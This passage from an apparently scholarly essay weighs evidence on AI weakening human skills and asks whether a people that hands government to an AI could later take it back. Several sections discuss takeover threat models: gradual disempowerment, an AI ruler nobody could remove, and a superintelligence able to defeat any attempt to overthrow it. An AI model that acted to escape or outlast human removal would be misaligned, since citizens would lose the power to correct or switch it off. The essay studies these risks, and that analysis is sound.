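Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics pupils in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the main figures. Some pupils practised with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that had instructions designed to protect learning, and some without AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised performance by 48 per cent and the protected one by 127 per cent. When the pupils later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 per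 cent worse than those who had practised without AI. The protected version largely avoided this harm.

Some of the pupils were learning least when they looked most successful, so a teacher who saw only the practice sheets would have thought the ordinary chatbot was helping.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among adults at work. Their research was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library new to all of them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

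The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. This matters for override because someone supervising an AI needs above all to find its mistakes.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

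| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
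| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Some people therefore used AI and learned about as much as those without it. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to work, so the selection problem arises here too. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show what anyone remembered a month later.

Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant that responded only to questions. They expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that do the work without being asked for each step, because writing a question takes some thought.

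*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved people's results while they had it, but once it was taken away they did worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that AI gets people used to immediate answers, so they miss the experience of working through a difficulty. This would matter a good deal if it carried over to politics, where residents trying to stop a hospital closure may have to keep at it for a year.

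*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on puzzles without AI before and after a stage in which they could ask for simulated AI help. People asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. They may have been struggling anyway, but the result suggests that making AI cheaper and easier to use may lead people to practise less.

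Larger studies of ordinary use are harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The researchers searched practice records for signs that people might be using AI as a substitute for practice. Stronger signs were associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite contests. The researchers suggest that these contests, which ban AI, select people who use it to support their practice. But the elite programmers may have been more motivated from the start.

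### Tutors and shortcuts

The protected tutor in the mathematics experiment suggests that design can prevent much of the harm. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of disadvantaged students, likewise concludes that AI can help people manage their own learning if it prompts them to plan and reflect instead of giving them answers.

People don't always want that kind of help, though. In an early pilot of the coding experiment, 35 per cent of participants used AI after being told not to, as did about a quarter in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. They were paid crowd workers who had a reason to finish quickly, but so do citizens with jobs and children. FutureEd, an education think tank, notes Anthropic's own finding that many college students appear to use AI to get answers.

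None of this shows that AI is making whole populations less capable. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is hard to tell. Experiments can measure what people have learned, but only in small groups. Companies' records of AI use cover vast numbers of people, but they don't show what those people could do without AI.

### When the adviser is wrong

People who still have a skill may stop using it to check a machine's answers. Sánchez reviews an experiment in which people reading breast scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had been trained in how AI works, so knowing in general that AI makes mistakes was not enough for them to catch a particular one.

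People also ignore good advice. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. So keeping a person in charge can fail either because she accepts the AI's errors or because she overrules it when it is right.

People who see cases one at a time can't detect some errors. Sánchez describes a model that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers tested it independently, and it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A doctor can notice when a prediction doesn't fit the patient in front of her, but staff who routinely used the model hadn't noticed that it performed poorly across patients.

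Government decisions have the same problem. A tenant whose repair request is refused can check whether the refusal makes sense for her flat, but she can't see from her own case that the AI refuses twice as many requests from her district as from the next one. To find that out, somebody has to collect hundreds of cases and know how to compare them. Such a pattern could go unnoticed even if every citizen checked her own decision letters carefully.

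### Voters and chatbots

People already use AI for politics, but mostly to find information, write and work with documents rather than to argue. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined conversations that touched on subjects such as public institutions, taxes, courts and parties, and those three activities made up 89.5 per cent of what users did. A chatbot that explains a benefits form may help more people claim what they are owed. But someone who fills in the form alone may also learn which office makes the rules, and the study did not test whether users learned that.

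The best evidence on political knowledge comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues first surveyed 2,499 eligible British voters just after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of the sample, said they had used one to look into politics or current affairs before the vote.

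The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the main trial, participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. They researched two of these subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements again. Belief in the true statements rose by 0.13 points with a chatbot and 0.08 with search, while belief in the false ones fell by 0.18 points with a chatbot and 0.10 with search. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, and search users took about 20.

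These changes are small, and the difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search work equally well. This slightly overstates their result, because the margin of error also includes differences larger than those they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. But the study gives no sign that chatbots leave people worse informed than search does.

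In further trials, the researchers told a chatbot to be persuasive or to agree with whatever the user believed. Neither instruction changed the results. However, the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that much larger experiments show AI can sway political opinions.

The comparison with search omits much of what matters to the educative argument. The researchers chose the subjects and told people to look into them, so the trials can't show whether people who rely on AI become less willing to look into anything. The participants also didn't have to weigh one value against another or defend a view to someone who disagreed. They learned some facts, which are the part of civic capacity that a chatbot can best supply.

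*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), a smaller study, measured how people's political knowledge, and their confidence that they understood an issue, changed after they talked to a chatbot. It mainly concludes that users' engagement and political efficacy matter more than the quality of the chatbot's explanations. If people who already feel capable learn more, chatbots could widen the gap between active and inactive citizens.

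*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that. It tested a chatbot that helps voters compare parties, and people with moderately low political efficacy were more likely than the most confident to report learning a lot. But these are users' own reports, and people who used chatbots daily or liked AI also reported learning more. Pupils in the mathematics experiment did well in practice and badly afterwards, so we should be careful about treating people's sense that they have learned as evidence that they have.

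### Capacity dissolution

Nobody can check everything a modern government does, with or without AI. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) tries to identify which abilities people still need when a machine does the work well.

Yao starts by imagining an AI that carries out every task perfectly once people have given it a goal. This is a deliberate concession. If learning matters only because today's AI makes mistakes, each better model makes learning matter less. But a perfect AI of this kind still has no authority to choose its own goals, so people have to be able to do five things:

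- decide what the system is for, and change their minds about it;
- give reasons for its decisions that others can examine;
- challenge a decision and get it corrected;
- refuse to use the system and rebuild the practice in another way;
- take part in the shared activities through which people learn the other four.

Yao calls the decline of these abilities "capacity dissolution". In one of the paper's examples, a public agency sends an applicant a clear and correct decision, but nobody she can reach is able to explain the reason for the rule. This differs from ordinary deskilling because it can happen while specialists keep their skills and a formal right of appeal exists. It is easy to overlook because letters get clearer and decisions faster while the understanding behind them disappears. Each task successfully handed over to AI can then remove another chance to practise these abilities.

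On Yao's account, a society needs some people who can build its systems, others who can interpret them, affected people who can challenge them, and institutions that can revise them, but not everyone has to become an expert. Suppose an AI decides who gets council housing. A family that is turned down needs to know that it can object and where to get help. An adviser needs to understand the rules well enough to see that the AI has counted a temporary carer as a lodger. An engineer needs to be able to find out why, and a committee needs the power to change the rule. If the advisers retire and nobody replaces them, the family's problem will never reach the engineers, however skilled they are.

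This is a more realistic standard than Mill's hope that public duties would educate citizens in general, and it answers the objection that most citizens take no part in politics anyway. But the argument is conceptual, without measurements, and leaves open how many advisers are enough. The people who build and interpret the systems could also use their knowledge to serve themselves. Yao recognises this danger and wants people well beyond a circle of experts to be able to challenge decisions.

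A supporter of the algocrat would also reject Yao's assumption that the AI has no right to set its own goals, because the algocrat exists to set them. Yao therefore explains what people need to remain in charge of an AI, but does not answer someone who thinks people should hand over that role.

### From the clinic to the council chamber

The clearest findings concern individual skills that people practise often and researchers can score. An endoscopist, for example, may do hundreds of colonoscopies a year, and a laboratory can confirm what she found. Most people, by contrast, rarely use their civic capacity, and often nobody can tell afterwards whether they used it well.

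Losing a skill is therefore mainly a danger for the few who do public work regularly. For everyone else, the greater danger is never acquiring it. The evidence that AI can prevent learning is also stronger than the evidence that it destroys existing skill. But the learners in those studies were studying algebra or a programming library, and nobody knows whether AI also prevents people from learning to chair a meeting or judge whether a compromise is fair.

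Civic capacity is also shared. If one resident at a public meeting spots the flaw in a plan and the others listen, it doesn't matter that the others missed it. A town could therefore lose many of its capable people before its decisions suffered. Those decisions might then get worse quite suddenly, when the last person who could read the accounts moved away. Residents also rely on what they know about each other, such as which neighbours will turn up and whose word the others trust. A test of individuals would miss all of this. The history of peoples who lost their political life under human rulers may be a better guide.

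Another difference suggests that the experiments may understate how much automated rule would weaken people's judgment. The doctors still had to treat their patients, and the pupils knew they had schoolwork to do without AI. Under automated rule, most people would lose the task itself, and with it the practical motive that Mill thought they needed to exercise their judgment.

But the experiments give no reason to expect people's judgment to fail altogether. People mostly got worse at the specific tasks they had handed over, and citizens under an AI government would still use their judgment at home and at work. Liu's finding that people gave up sooner comes closest to showing a more general weakness.

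No study has measured civic capacity under automated rule, because no country has lived under it. Researchers could start on a smaller scale, for example in towns where software is about to take over decisions on housing or school places. They could test whether residents know who sets the rules, can spot an unfair one and can organise to change it. They could then repeat the test every few years, both in those towns and in similar ones that keep human decision-makers. The first test would need to take place before the software is introduced, so that researchers could tell what it had changed.

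## Could a people that had handed over government take it back?

Many peoples have lived for decades under human rulers they could not remove, and some later governed themselves again. Their experience bears on the third use of civic capacity, keeping or recovering control of government. A people that hands its decisions to an AI may never want them back, but it might still want to maintain its civic capacity in case it does.

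### Augustus and Tiberius

Mill ends his attack on the good despot with the example of Augustus, the first Roman emperor, who brought peace after decades of civil war and then ruled for about forty years. His successor, Tiberius, became notorious for treason trials. Mill thought the Romans would probably have rebelled against Tiberius if "nearly two generations of that mild slavery" had not first broken their spirit. On this account, the harm done by a mild ruler appears only when a worse one takes over.

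The Romans had other reasons not to rebel. Tiberius controlled the army, and many people must have preferred a bad emperor to another civil war. Practice in self-government had not saved the Republic either, since the men who fought its civil wars were among the most experienced politicians in Rome.

Rome came closer to a test in AD 41, when officers of the imperial guard murdered Tiberius's successor, Caligula. The Senate met and debated restoring the Republic, which hardly anyone alive could remember. The senators could not agree, partly because some hoped to become emperor, and the guard soon made Claudius emperor. The senators lacked both unity and soldiers, so the episode doesn't show which mattered more.

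### Tocqueville's guardians

Tocqueville thought modern peoples faced a more thorough despotism than Rome's. The emperors could be violent, he writes, but they left most of daily life alone, and many towns still ran their own affairs. So many Romans outside the capital would have kept some practice in public business under Augustus. He thought no ruler had ever tried to direct every subject's life, partly because none had the information or the officials to do it.

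Tocqueville feared that a modern government might kindly look after people's safety, pleasures and work while keeping them in "perpetual childhood". A parent gives similar care but prepares children for adulthood. An AI ruler could have the information and reach that Tocqueville describes, though it might not want to keep anyone dependent.

People might elect such a government and think themselves free because they had chosen their own guardians. Tocqueville doubted that elections would protect them for long, because he could not see how people who had given up the habit of governing themselves would choose their rulers well. He thought people learn more from small matters, which come up every day and affect everyone, than from great ones such as national elections, which are rare. Under Sætra's scheme, citizens would settle a society's fundamental values and an AI would do most of the rest,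 so people would be left with the part of government that Tocqueville thought taught them least.

But Tocqueville did not think the loss had to be permanent. He expected a system that combined free elections with a despotic administration to collapse, after which the nation would either "create freer institutions" or submit to a single master. He did not say what would determine which of these happened.

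### What recovery takes

Suppose an AI has run a country's courts, hospitals and pensions well for thirty years, and then begins to neglect the countryside. To take back control, people would have to do four things:

- Notice that something has gone wrong. A farmer knows that his own operation was late, but somebody has to find out that operations are late in every rural district.
- Agree on what it is. Some people will blame the AI, others the doctors, and city-dwellers may see no problem at all.
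- Act together. Enough people have to vote, strike or refuse to cooperate at the same time, and each has to expect the others to do it too.
- Run the country afterwards. Somebody has to pay the pensions on the first of the month.

Noticing that automated rule is failing may be easier than it sounds. Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* defends democracy partly as a way of correcting errors. To vote a government out, voters need to know only that things are going badly, not which policy would be best. But this works best for failures people can feel, such as rising prices. To detect other failures they need statistics, which may come from the system they are judging.

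Running the country after taking government back would be harder than after an ordinary election, when another party is ready to take office and the civil service stays. A country that switched off an AI ruler would lose its ministers, its officials and perhaps its records at once. The people who once did the work may also be gone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people have less reason to learn a job once they expect a machine to do it, even before the machine arrives. A country might therefore run short of people who understand its pension rules before it hands pensions over to an AI.

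The country could instead install another AI, much as voters replace one party with another. It would then need fewer trained officials, but it would still need enough people who could choose the new system and tell whether it had the same fault as the old one.

A people can also have all these abilities and still fail, because the ruler controls the police or the power stations. Lack of ability and lack of power can look the same from outside, since either way people go on obeying. Most historical cases involve some of each.

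### After communism

Communist rule in Eastern Europe lasted about forty-five years. Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2013), in *Associated with the Past?*, used 157 surveys from 66 countries to examine how much people there took part in civic life afterwards. Their main analysis counted the types of voluntary organisation, such as religious groups, sports clubs and professional bodies, that people belonged to between 1990 and 2002. Their estimate implies that people in ex-communist countries belonged to about 60 per cent fewer types than people elsewhere. The gap hardly narrowed during the first ten years.

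Much of this gap had causes other than lost practice. Ex-communist countries had fewer regular churchgoers, who are more likely to join groups, and many were in deep economic trouble. After Pop-Eleches and Tucker adjusted for such differences, a gap of about 35 per cent remained. The gap between East and West Germans, who shared a language and much of their history, was about 27 per cent before any such adjustment, with a wide margin of error.

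Two further results fit the claim that people lose the habit of taking part. People who had lived under communism for longer belonged to fewer organisations, and years spent under it between the ages of six and seventeen had an especially strong effect. The gap was also larger in the republics that had belonged to the Soviet Union between the world wars, where communism lasted more than seventy years.

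But communist governments pushed people into official youth leagues and unions as well as taking decisions away from them, and many people may have avoided organisations later because they had had enough of them. An AI ruler would not need to do this. But if resentment were the whole explanation, the gap should have been widest among people who grew up under the most coercive governments. Pop-Eleches and Tucker instead found particularly strong effects among those who grew up in what they call the post-totalitarian years, when communist rule was generally milder. That fits Mill's suspicion of mild rulers, although these governments were mild mainly by comparison with Stalin's.

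Membership is also a poor measure of ability. A Hungarian who joined no clubs in 1995 may still have been able to judge a budget. *Communist Legacies and post-communist political participation* (Pop-Eleches and Tucker, 2013), a conference paper, found a similar gap in political participation, and its preliminary results suggested that economic factors explained most of it. People struggling to pay the rent may stay out of politics even though they still know how to take part.

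Some evidence suggests that the gap affected government itself. Pop-Eleches's *Communist Development and the Post-Communist Democratic Deficit* finds that ex-communist countries were less democratic than their level of development would predict, and traces this to weaker democratic attitudes and lower participation. Causation could also run the other way, since people have less reason to take part when their government ignores elections.

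Pop-Eleches and Tucker expect the gap in membership to close eventually. If they are right, the loss is temporary, and a people could rebuild the habit after recovering its freedom. But it would first need enough ability left to recover that freedom.

### The wish to govern, and the confidence to do it

People's wish to govern themselves may not match their ability to do so. *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2023) studied the wish for democracy using surveys of about 560,000 people in 110 countries. It compared age groups in the same country that had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. Its main index of support combines answers to questions about a democratic system, a strong leader who ignores parliament, army rule, and having experts rather than the government make decisions. The question about experts is close to one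 about AI epistocracy.

Ten more years under democracy raised people's support for it by about 4 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely their answers differ. On that estimate, missing thirty years of democracy would lower a generation's support by about 12 per cent of one, a small difference. Nearly all of the effect came from democracies that had performed well, for example by delivering economic growth and controlling corruption.

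Acemoglu and colleagues found little sign that successful autocracies win people over in the same way. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that people would become devoted to a competent AI ruler. But no autocracy has governed as well as the imagined AI, and every one has had a privileged group of people for others to resent. The effects of successful democracy were not confined to the young, so people can come to value democracy late in life.

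People's confidence in their ability to govern may change faster than their wish to do it. In 2007 the Danish government merged many municipalities and left others unchanged, cutting the total from 271 to 98. In *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy* (2011), David Dreyer Lassen and Søren Serritzlew compared surveys from before and after the reform. They found that living in a larger municipality substantially lowered people's internal political efficacy, which is their belief that they can understand and take part in politics.

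The Danes kept their votes, but their municipalities became larger. The central government imposed the change, so people had not sorted themselves into large and small municipalities, which makes the study better evidence than most that changing an institution can change citizens. But a larger municipality is harder to understand, so people who felt less able to follow its business may have been right. The study doesn't show that they had become less able to run a small one.

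### Quick recoveries

Some peoples have recovered much faster than Mill or Tocqueville would lead us to expect. Portugal had been under dictatorship for 48 years when army officers overthrew the government in April 1974. A year later, more than nine in ten registered voters voted for an assembly to write a constitution. Spain held free elections in June 1977, less than two years after the death of Francisco Franco, who had ruled since the 1930s. In Poland, after some 35 years of communist rule, the independent trade union Solidarity gained millions of members within months of its founding in 1980. The members elected their own delegates and negotiated with the government.

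These cases are strong evidence against the idea that a people forgets how to act together within a generation or two. They are weaker evidence that it keeps every part of civic capacity. High turnout shows eagerness rather than judgment, and Portugal went through six provisional governments in a little over two years. It is also easy to choose only successes as examples. Egyptians elected a president in 2012, after six decades under rulers who came from the army, but the army removed him a year later. This failure reflected Egyptians' lack of power at least as much as a lack of ability.

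The countries that recovered also had help that people under an AI might not have. Human dictators need administrators, so when a dictatorship ends there are still people who know how to run a hospital or collect a tax. After a short dictatorship, some of the old politicians are still alive. Konrad Adenauer, who became West Germany's first chancellor in 1949, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis removed him in 1933. Portugal and Spain had exiles who came home and democratic neighbours whose institutions they could copy, but there would be no such neighbours if AI governed everywhere.

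Strong grievances also united many people in these countries. An AI that governed well would not give people such grievances until its rule failed.

### How fast does the ability fade?

The historical cases suggest that civic capacity lasts longer than Mill feared, but they don't give a rate. Some invented figures show how much depends on it. Let civic capacity be 100 on the day an AI takes over, and suppose people need 50 to recover control. If capacity falls by 5 per cent a year without practice, then after *t* years it is

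100 × 0.95<sup>*t*</sup>.

That gives 51 after 13 years and 49 after 14. From year 15 on, people would be unable to take government back.

Suppose also that the AI's rule has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, perhaps because the AI pursues a harmful aim or because somebody gains control of it. The chance that it fails within 30 years is 1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or 26 per cent. If it fails in the first 14 years, people can still recover. The chance that it fails in years 15 to 30 is 0.99<sup>14</sup> − 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or 13 per cent, so about half the risk falls after people have lost the ability to recover.

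If capacity falls by only 2 per cent a year, it is still 55 after 30 years and does not drop below 50 until year 35. No failure within the first 30 years would then come too late. The table shows how other assumptions change the result, keeping the 1 per cent yearly chance of failure:

| Assumptions | Capacity too low from | Failure too late to reverse, within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
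| Falls 5% a year; recovery needs 50 | Year 14 | 13% | 50% |
| Falls 2% a year; recovery needs 50 | Year 35 | 0% | 34% |
| Falls 5% a year; recovery needs 70 | Year 7 | 19% | 57% |
| Falls 5% a year; the need starts at 50 and rises 2% a year | Year 10 | 16% | 54% |
| Falls, but never below 60; recovery needs 50 | Never | 0% | 0% |

In the fourth row, recovery may get harder as the AI takes on more of the administration. In the last row, workplaces, choirs and school boards give people enough practice to stop the decline. If the last row is right, the insurance argument fails, because people would still be able to recover without taking part in government.

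Portugal's 48-year dictatorship provides a rough check. If the Portuguese still had a capacity of 50 when it ended, their capacity had fallen by no more than about 1.4 per cent a year, or had stopped falling at some point. But the dictatorship employed many of them, so an AI ruler could leave people with less practice than the Portuguese had.

Civic capacity also probably wouldn't decline by a steady percentage each year. If most of the loss comes as people with experience of governing die, the steepest fall might come forty or fifty years after the handover, or later still if they teach their children. The model also treats the chance of failure as fixed, although citizens who can check an AI may catch small faults before they grow.

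### Able but powerless

The model assumes that a people with enough capacity can act on it. But people can have the capacity without the power to use it, as happened in Flint, Michigan. In late 2011 the state governor put the city under an appointed emergency manager, who took over the powers of the mayor and council. In April 2014, while an emergency manager was in charge, the city began drawing its water from the Flint River to save money. The water corroded the pipes, and lead got into people's homes. Residents complained almost at once, marched, and worked with scientists who tested the water. In March 2015 the city council voted 7 to 1 to return to the old supply, but the manager refused. The city switched back that October, after doctors had found raised levels of lead in children's blood.

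After more than two years without control of their city, the people of Flint noticed the failure, largely agreed on it and acted together, but they lacked the authority to switch the city's water source. A few years is too short to show whether rule by appointed managers weakens civic capacity. Residents also still voted in state and national elections, which gave them some outside pressure on the city's government.

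Kulveit and colleagues argue that people everywhere could end up in a worse position than Flint's, without any AI rebelling. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need their work and thought.
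3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those results more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can use the money to influence the law.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them, perhaps not even enough to survive.

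Governments have needed people to pay taxes and enforce orders, and officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI produced the government's income and ran the police, no official could refuse an order on grounds of conscience, and the government might prevent a protest before it began. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil and have less need to listen to their citizens. People might still vote, but they would have no say in the important decisions.

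This argument doesn't depend on people becoming less capable. A country full of excellent citizens could still lose control of its government, and their civic capacity would then be no use for taking it back. Capacity may therefore be most valuable earlier, while citizens can still refuse to hand over power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include pressures that worsen the loss of power but none that counter it. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight over it. He argues that they may do so well before AI has the powers they fear, because people act on what they expect. Bank customers, for example, withdraw their savings because of a rumour. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

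He is right that history contains far more conflict than these scenarios do. But conflict can speed up a handover as well as stop it, for instance if a frightened public demands a ruler who will restore order. Effective resistance also depends on people who can organise, and a people that has lost the habit of organising may not manage it.

Goldstein and Salib doubt the comparison with oil states. The theory behind it concerns governments that get their income from abroad and need only a few citizens to collect it. If citizens owned the AI systems and paid tax on the systems' earnings, the government would still depend on them, and they could withhold their taxes much as workers strike. Even if one company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib expect that a majority could vote to tax the company heavily or take it over.

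This reply works well for a country that uses AI throughout its economy but is still governed by people. It works less well once an AI makes the binding decisions, because a majority can tax the company only if somebody carries out its vote, and under rule without override nobody has to carry it out.

### When the premium is too high

A supporter of AI rule could accept that civic capacity fades and still oppose keeping people in practice, because people who make real decisions will make some worse than the AI's, as when the town votes for the wrong flood barrier. Suppose such mistakes do 1 unit of harm a year, or 30 units over 30 years. With a 13 per cent chance of a failure that comes too late to reverse, keeping people in practice is worthwhile only if such a failure would do more than about 230 units of harm.

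Now suppose the AI is far more reliable, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year. The chance of a failure in years 15 to 30 drops to 0.16 per cent, and the failure would have to cause a loss of about 19,000 units to justify the same premium. If even a practised people could remove the AI only half the time, both thresholds double. People often make this kind of judgment, which is why few households in a modern city keep a well in case the waterworks fail.

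A defender of participation can answer that a failed waterworks gets repaired, whereas an AI ruler that nobody could remove might govern badly for centuries, so the loss could be far more than 19,000 units. But a large enough loss would justify almost any sacrifice to avoid almost any risk, and human governments can also cause lasting disasters. They have started wars that killed tens of millions, and more of them now have nuclear weapons. A fair comparison has to count both the catastrophe an AI ruler might cause and those a good one might prevent.

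The stronger answer is that nobody could know the AI was that reliable. If an AI governed for 30 years without failing, its yearly chance of failure could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Showing from its record alone that the yearly chance was below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a failure. Three thousand AI-run towns could build up that record in a decade, but only if their failures were independent. If they all used the same AI, one flaw could affect them all at once. An AI that ran towns well might also behave differently if it controlled an army.

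Engineers could also look for evidence inside the system, as they do when they certify a bridge without waiting for centuries of traffic. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that an AI's decisions might be too complex for people to review properly, and that reviewers might have to rely on more AI. Until there is a way to show that an AI ruler is reliable enough, people have reason to keep practising self-government, at least where their mistakes would do little harm.

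### The pets of kind owners

The power to remove an AI ruler becomes less valuable as insurance as the AI becomes more reliable. The philosopher Robert Sparrow offers a reason for keeping that power, and his reason does not weaken as reliability improves. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023), he draws on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that treats freedom as the absence of a master.

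In the version developed by the philosopher Philip Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests, even if it never interferes. A dog whose owner lets it roam the house still depends on the owner's permission. In the same way, people ruled by a benevolent AI would be unfree if the AI could change how it treated them and they could not stop it.

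On this view, laws can interfere with people without dominating them if people can contest those laws. The government has to give reasons that citizens accept, and something has to check its power when they don't. For Sparrow, the final check is that citizens can overthrow the government. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human being, could presumably defeat any attempt to overthrow it.

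Sparrow considers two ways people might avoid being dominated by an AI that governs them. First, the AI might only carry out people's decisions, like a good civil servant. But if it were powerful enough to ignore those decisions, people would still depend on its willingness to obey. Second, its builders might guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that it would still dominate people if it could harm them whenever it chose. Only an AI that was unable to act against their interests would leave them free. He doubts that anyone could build in such a limit, and if they did, the AI might hold permanently to a mistaken idea of those interests.

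One objection is that few citizens today could overthrow their government by force either. A republican can answer that a modern army consists of people who may refuse to fire on their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this check, among others. It is also unclear how much this freedom is worth. A woman whose son is alive because of the AI's health policy may not mind that the AI could, in theory, have decided otherwise. She might call herself lucky rather than enslaved, and Sparrow would reply that she should not have to rely on luck.

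Sparrow's argument also gives only limited support to civic education. If an AI could defeat any attempt to remove it, civic capacity would not make people any freer. He therefore concludes that there is strong reason to halt research that might produce such an AI, rather than to prepare citizens for life under it. Where people can still switch an AI off, however, civic capacity is part of what makes them free. Even if they never need the switch, they have power over the AI only if they could tell when to use it and could manage without the AI afterwards.

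## Can citizens keep real practice in governing while AI does much of the work?

If people want to be able to switch off an AI, they have to be able to manage without it. Several proposals would let a society hand much of the work of government to AI while its citizens keep practicing how to govern. How well each proposal would work depends on which features of participation people learn from.

### Four tests

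The educative argument suggests four tests:

- The decision is real. What citizens decide changes what happens, and they have to live with it. Mill's jurors follow the evidence because the verdict depends on them.
- Citizens do the reasoning. The programmers who fixed their own errors learned more than those who had an AI do it.
- They meet people who disagree. The grocer on the poor-relief board learns to look beyond his own taxes because the other members make him defend his view.
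- Many take part. A country that trains 200 excellent citizens and leaves everyone else watching has educated 200 people.

These tests come from the argument, and the evidence for them is uneven. The participants in Dallas gained confidence without deciding anything, for example.

It is also hard to pass all four tests at once. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma" between political equality, wide participation and careful deliberation. A national election gives everyone an equal vote but requires little discussion, while a citizens' assembly discusses carefully but has room for very few people. The paper, written mostly by people who work at Google DeepMind, examines whether AI could ease this conflict.

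### AI advises and people decide

The most cautious proposal keeps AI as an adviser. An AI might draft the plan for a region's hospitals, and an elected assembly would vote on it. Schmidt and Sorota favour this use of AI because they think logistics have always limited democracy, since millions of people can't meet in one room and no official can read everything they write. AI can summarise thousands of public comments, put a bill into plain language and help people say what they want. Their example is vTaiwan, a platform that used AI-powered tools to hold a wide public discussion after Uber's arrival in Taiwan in 2013 set taxi drivers against riders.

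*Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay published by Free Systems, is more ambitious. It compares AI to the printing press, which the French mathematician Condorcet credited with bringing about the Enlightenment and modern democracy. Printing made information easier to get, and AI also makes it easier to find and analyse. The essay cites a study by Snyder and Strömberg, which found that where American newspapers covered politics more intensively, voters knew more about their candidates and voted less along party lines, and their legislators worked harder. An AI that could answer each voter's own questions might have a much larger effect.

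This is a strong case on the fourth test. With an AI's help, a nurse with twenty minutes after a shift could understand a hospital plan that she would otherwise ignore. But the AI can also supply a conclusion, whereas someone reading a pamphlet still has to work out what she thinks. The political scientist David Altman argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that AI summaries of complex laws create a "mirage of public understanding", because people feel informed without grasping the trade-offs. Even so, he recommends publicly supported AI tools that summarise the pros, cons and costs of ballot measures, along with a compulsory period of moderated public debate before each vote so that people have time to discuss what they have read.

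AI can also prompt people to reason for themselves. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before discussing an issue, some participants reflected on it with a chatbot that structured their thinking without steering it, some reflected alone, and others did not reflect. The participants then held the discussions themselves. Discussions that followed reflection with the chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality, and the gain was largest in groups that disagreed. Chatbot users also reported more empathy with those who disagreed with them. The effect is modest and was measured in a single discussion, so it doesn't show that participants would argue better next time without the chatbot.

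### An adviser that out-argues experts

People have less reason to study a plan when the adviser who wrote it is nearly always right. An assembly could counter this by having its members write down their own views before they see the AI's recommendation. It could also ask the AI for two plans, with the best case for each and no recommendation. Having to choose would make the members think harder, but they would lose some of the benefit of the AI's judgment.

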